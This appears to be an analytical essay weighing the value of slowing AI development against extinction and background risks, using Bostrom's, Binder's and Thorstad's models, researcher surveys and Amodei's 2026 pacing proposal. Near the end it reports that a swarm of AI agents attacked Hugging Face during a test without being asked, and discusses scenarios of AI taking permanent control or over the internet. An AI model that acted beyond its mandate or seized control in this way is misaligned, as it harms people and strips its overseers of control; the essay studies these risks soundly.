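*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it put off settling them. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian might conclude that she should speed up technology at almost any risk.

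Bostrom concludes that she should care about safety instead, because extinction loses the whole future and a delay loses only a sliver of it. Suppose the future could last a billion years, so that each year of delay loses a billionth of its value, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy it. Raising that chance to 81% at the cost of a delay of t years is an improvement if

0.81 × (1 − t / 10⁹) > 0.80

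Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 12 million years. Bostrom himself puts the figure at over 10 million. A one-year delay would therefore be justified if it raised the chance of survival by even slightly less than one in a billion.

The number of lives at stake cancels out of this calculation, so it doesn't matter whether people can live as simulations. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, a year's delay loses 1% of the future's value, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about 15 months. Most economists discount future benefits for one reason or another, but many philosophers see no reason to care less about someone's happiness just because it comes later.

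### When does waiting stop paying?

The calculation treats the delay itself as safe. In fact a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone while people waited, and superintelligence might have prevented it. Damon Binder's model, which implies that selfish actors will take bigger gambles than humanity should, includes this danger. Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the launch, and let q(t) be the risk that a launch after t years kills everyone. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all the other risks, and that the future after it is so valuable that nothing before it matters by comparison. The chance of reaching that future is then

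P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − q(t))

Waiting raises P as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than b. For example, if another year of research would raise that chance from 90% to 90.9%, a proportional gain of 1%, people should wait if the background risk is below 1% a year.

If research reduces the launch risk at a constant rate r, people should launch when it reaches

q* = b / (b + r)

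This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's for people alive today, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. Humanity is much less likely to go extinct in a given year than a person is to die, so it should wait longer to launch. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is down to 0.9%. For people alive today, it would be best to launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%.

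| Yearly background risk | Launch when risk reaches (research cuts it 1% a year) | Research cuts it 10% a year | Research cuts it 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. His model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else is certain to kill them eventually. That conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can make the world safer. If vaccines and arms treaties can lower the background risk, people can wait longer before launching.

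### What if every century is equally dangerous?

Both arguments assume that humanity will have a very long future if it gets through the launch. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model in which each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

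V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. Humanity is then certain to get this century, worth v, and at the end of it faces the same prospects as it does today, worth v(1 − r) / r. The gain is

[v + v(1 − r) / r] − v(1 − r) / r = v

Removing this century's risk adds one century to the value of the future, whatever the level of risk, r. The value rises from four centuries to five if r is 20%, and from 999 to 1,000 if r is 0.1%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now, but also that less of the future is likely to follow, and the two effects cancel exactly.

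With a 20% risk in every century, raising the chance of surviving this one from 80% to 81% adds 0.01 × v / 0.2 = 0.05v, or five years' worth of value. If each year of delay means losing one year of the better life that AI would bring, the extra percentage point is worth a delay of about five years, compared with 12 million years in Bostrom's trade-off.

Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figures. If the second century is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on, removing a 20% risk this century is worth 5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it is worth 45v. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by 90% in all of them is also worth 45v. These benefits are large, but far smaller than those Bostrom had in mind.

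### Will the danger pass?

The astronomical figures return if the risk is high now and falls later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, hopes humanity will grow wise enough to leave this period. The next table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of removing all of this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils.

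| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16v | 9v | 4v | 1.3v |
| 0.1% | 160v | 83v | 28v | 4v |
| 0.01% | 1,600v | 820v | 269v | 30v |

So the danger has to pass quickly, and the risk has to stay very low afterwards. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about one in 14 million per century. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in 10,000 per century, which alone is far too high.

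Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Ord hopes for greater patience and unity, but Thorstad points out that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so their governments would have at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk if they cared about everyone on Earth instead of only their own citizens. Leopold Aschenbrenner builds on Jones's idea that safety is a luxury good, and argues that richer societies will spend more on it. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it.

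Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could follow the settlers to Mars. Ord estimates that nearly all existential risk this century comes from dangers that people create, so Thorstad doesn't expect space settlement to end the time of perils soon.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself might end the time of perils by giving someone the power to manage every other risk. If that is right, surviving the launch is worth a great deal. But the same assumption makes waiting worse, because humanity stays exposed to the other dangers until the launch. Anyone who uses it to show how much a safe launch is worth must also count the background risk against any delay, as Binder does.

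Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody is entitled to assume a billion-year future, but his argument is weaker against someone who is merely unsure. If she gives a 1% chance to humanity lasting a billion years once it survives this century, raising its chance of surviving the century from 80% to 81% is still worth a delay of about 120,000 years. Relying on a 1% chance doesn't make her a fanatic, although relying on a chance of one in a trillion would come close. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues in a later paper that leading models overstate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. Even if he is right, a small reduction in risk may be worth a delay of a few years.

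### What do researchers think the risk is?

None of these models supplies the probability of an AI catastrophe, so people often take it from surveys. AI Impacts published the latest large one, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures. Asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave an average of 18.3% and a median of 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 survey, the average was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

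Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. Question wording can also change the answers a lot. In the same survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Since their answers differed by 56 years for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement, their estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe are unlikely to be precise.

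Other groups give very different numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports an estimate of near 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century, from an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5% before the speakers began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers had adapted their question from the 2023 survey, but people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

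Some insiders are just as worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The interviewers admit their sample isn't representative. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable. But International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

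Some alarming figures concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. The paper's definition of "catastrophic" includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Such a disaster would be terrible but would hardly affect whether humanity has a long future.

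### Extinction and loss of control

The AI Impacts question combines two outcomes that people may value very differently. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People might survive such a loss of control, as the conserved humans do in Forethought's comparison with giant pandas.

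Suppose someone puts the combined risk at 10%, made up of a 3% chance of extinction and a 7% chance that AI takes control for good but leaves people alive. With extinction at 0 and flourishing at 100, the expected loss depends on what life under AI would be worth:

| Value of surviving under AI control | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 10 = 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 100 = 10 |
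| −20 | 0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 120 = 11.4 |

Someone who cares only about people alive today might choose a figure near 90 if the AI looked after them well. On the impersonal view, a few billion comfortable people on one planet are worth almost nothing compared with a flourishing interstellar civilisation, so the figure would be near 0 unless the AI used the rest of the universe to create good lives. People who hold these two views can therefore disagree about how bad a 10% risk is even if they agree on every probability.

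### Acting on unreliable numbers

A maximiser doesn't need a reliable probability to make a choice. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, her overall chance of disaster from a single launch is 10%, and she should use that figure. For the same reason, if she trusted every researcher in the AI Impacts survey equally, she would use their mean estimate of 18.3% instead of the median. But she has little reason to trust them all equally, and surveying more researchers won't help much if they share the same mistakes.

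Her uncertainty matters more if she can test the system before she decides, as in Bostrom's model of when to end a pause. She also has to estimate how much her choice would change the risk, which surveys rarely cover. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To judge a slowdown, she would also need his estimate of the risk if one happened.

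As with policies X and Y, she may not need exact figures if she works out how large a reduction would be enough.

### Would an extra year or two be worth it?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

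Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to make the systems safer. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because studying the AI of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom also expects a pause to achieve most once researchers have the dangerous system to work with.

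On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a reduction of less than two in a billion in the risk of an AI catastrophe would justify a two-year delay, if the delay itself were safe. The table uses Binder's model to add the background risk, and shows how much a two-year slowdown must reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to leave humanity's overall chances no worse.

| AI risk without a slowdown | Reduction needed if background risk is 0.1% a year | If background risk is 1% a year |
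|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.19 points (6% of the risk) | 2.0 points (66%) |
| 18% | 0.16 points (0.9%) | 1.7 points (9%) |
| 50% | 0.10 points (0.2%) | 1.0 point (2%) |

With a background risk of 0.1%, the slowdown is worth it if it removes a tenth of the AI risk, which is much less than Amodei hopes for. This holds for all of these estimates, both the forecasters' and the more worried researchers'. In Thorstad's simple model, with a 20% risk every century, a two-year delay is worth it if it lowers the AI risk by about 0.4 percentage points. In Bostrom's model for existing people, the delay has to lower the risk by about 4 points if the AI risk is 18%, because many of those people would die during the delay.

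The case is weakest for someone who thinks the AI risk is about 3% and the background risk about 1% a year. At that background risk, humanity would have about a 63% chance of not surviving a century without superintelligence, far higher than Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks together. But the slowdown could add to the background risk.

A slowdown can increase the risk of catastrophe by helping less careful developers catch up. Suppose a careful company would launch with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one with a 30% risk, and the careless one has a 20% chance of launching first. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If a two-year slowdown raises the careless company's chance of launching first to 30%, the careful company has to reduce its own risk from 10% to about 7% to keep the overall risk at 14%.

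Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

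Enforcement could be dangerous too. Yudkowsky has proposed destroying data centres from the air if a country breaks an international limit on computing power, and such an attack on a nuclear power could start the kind of war that is part of the background risk. A slowdown could also leave a few companies or governments with lasting control over AI. If such control made the future permanently 1% worse, it would cancel a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of survival.

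These dangers are a reason to design a slowdown carefully, and they could outweigh its benefits if only the most careful developers took part. With broad participation, a two-year slowdown seems clearly worth it on the impersonal view. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey also wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

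In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, rather than being a fixed probability like a roll of the dice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is so confident about safety, and asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined.

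On the impersonal view, a universal pause of much more than two years could be worthwhile. If the AI risk is 18%, research cuts it by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait about 28 years. But safety research may not keep cutting the risk at that rate for decades if researchers can study only today's systems. Once they had learned what they could from those systems, they might have to build a slightly more capable one to make further progress.
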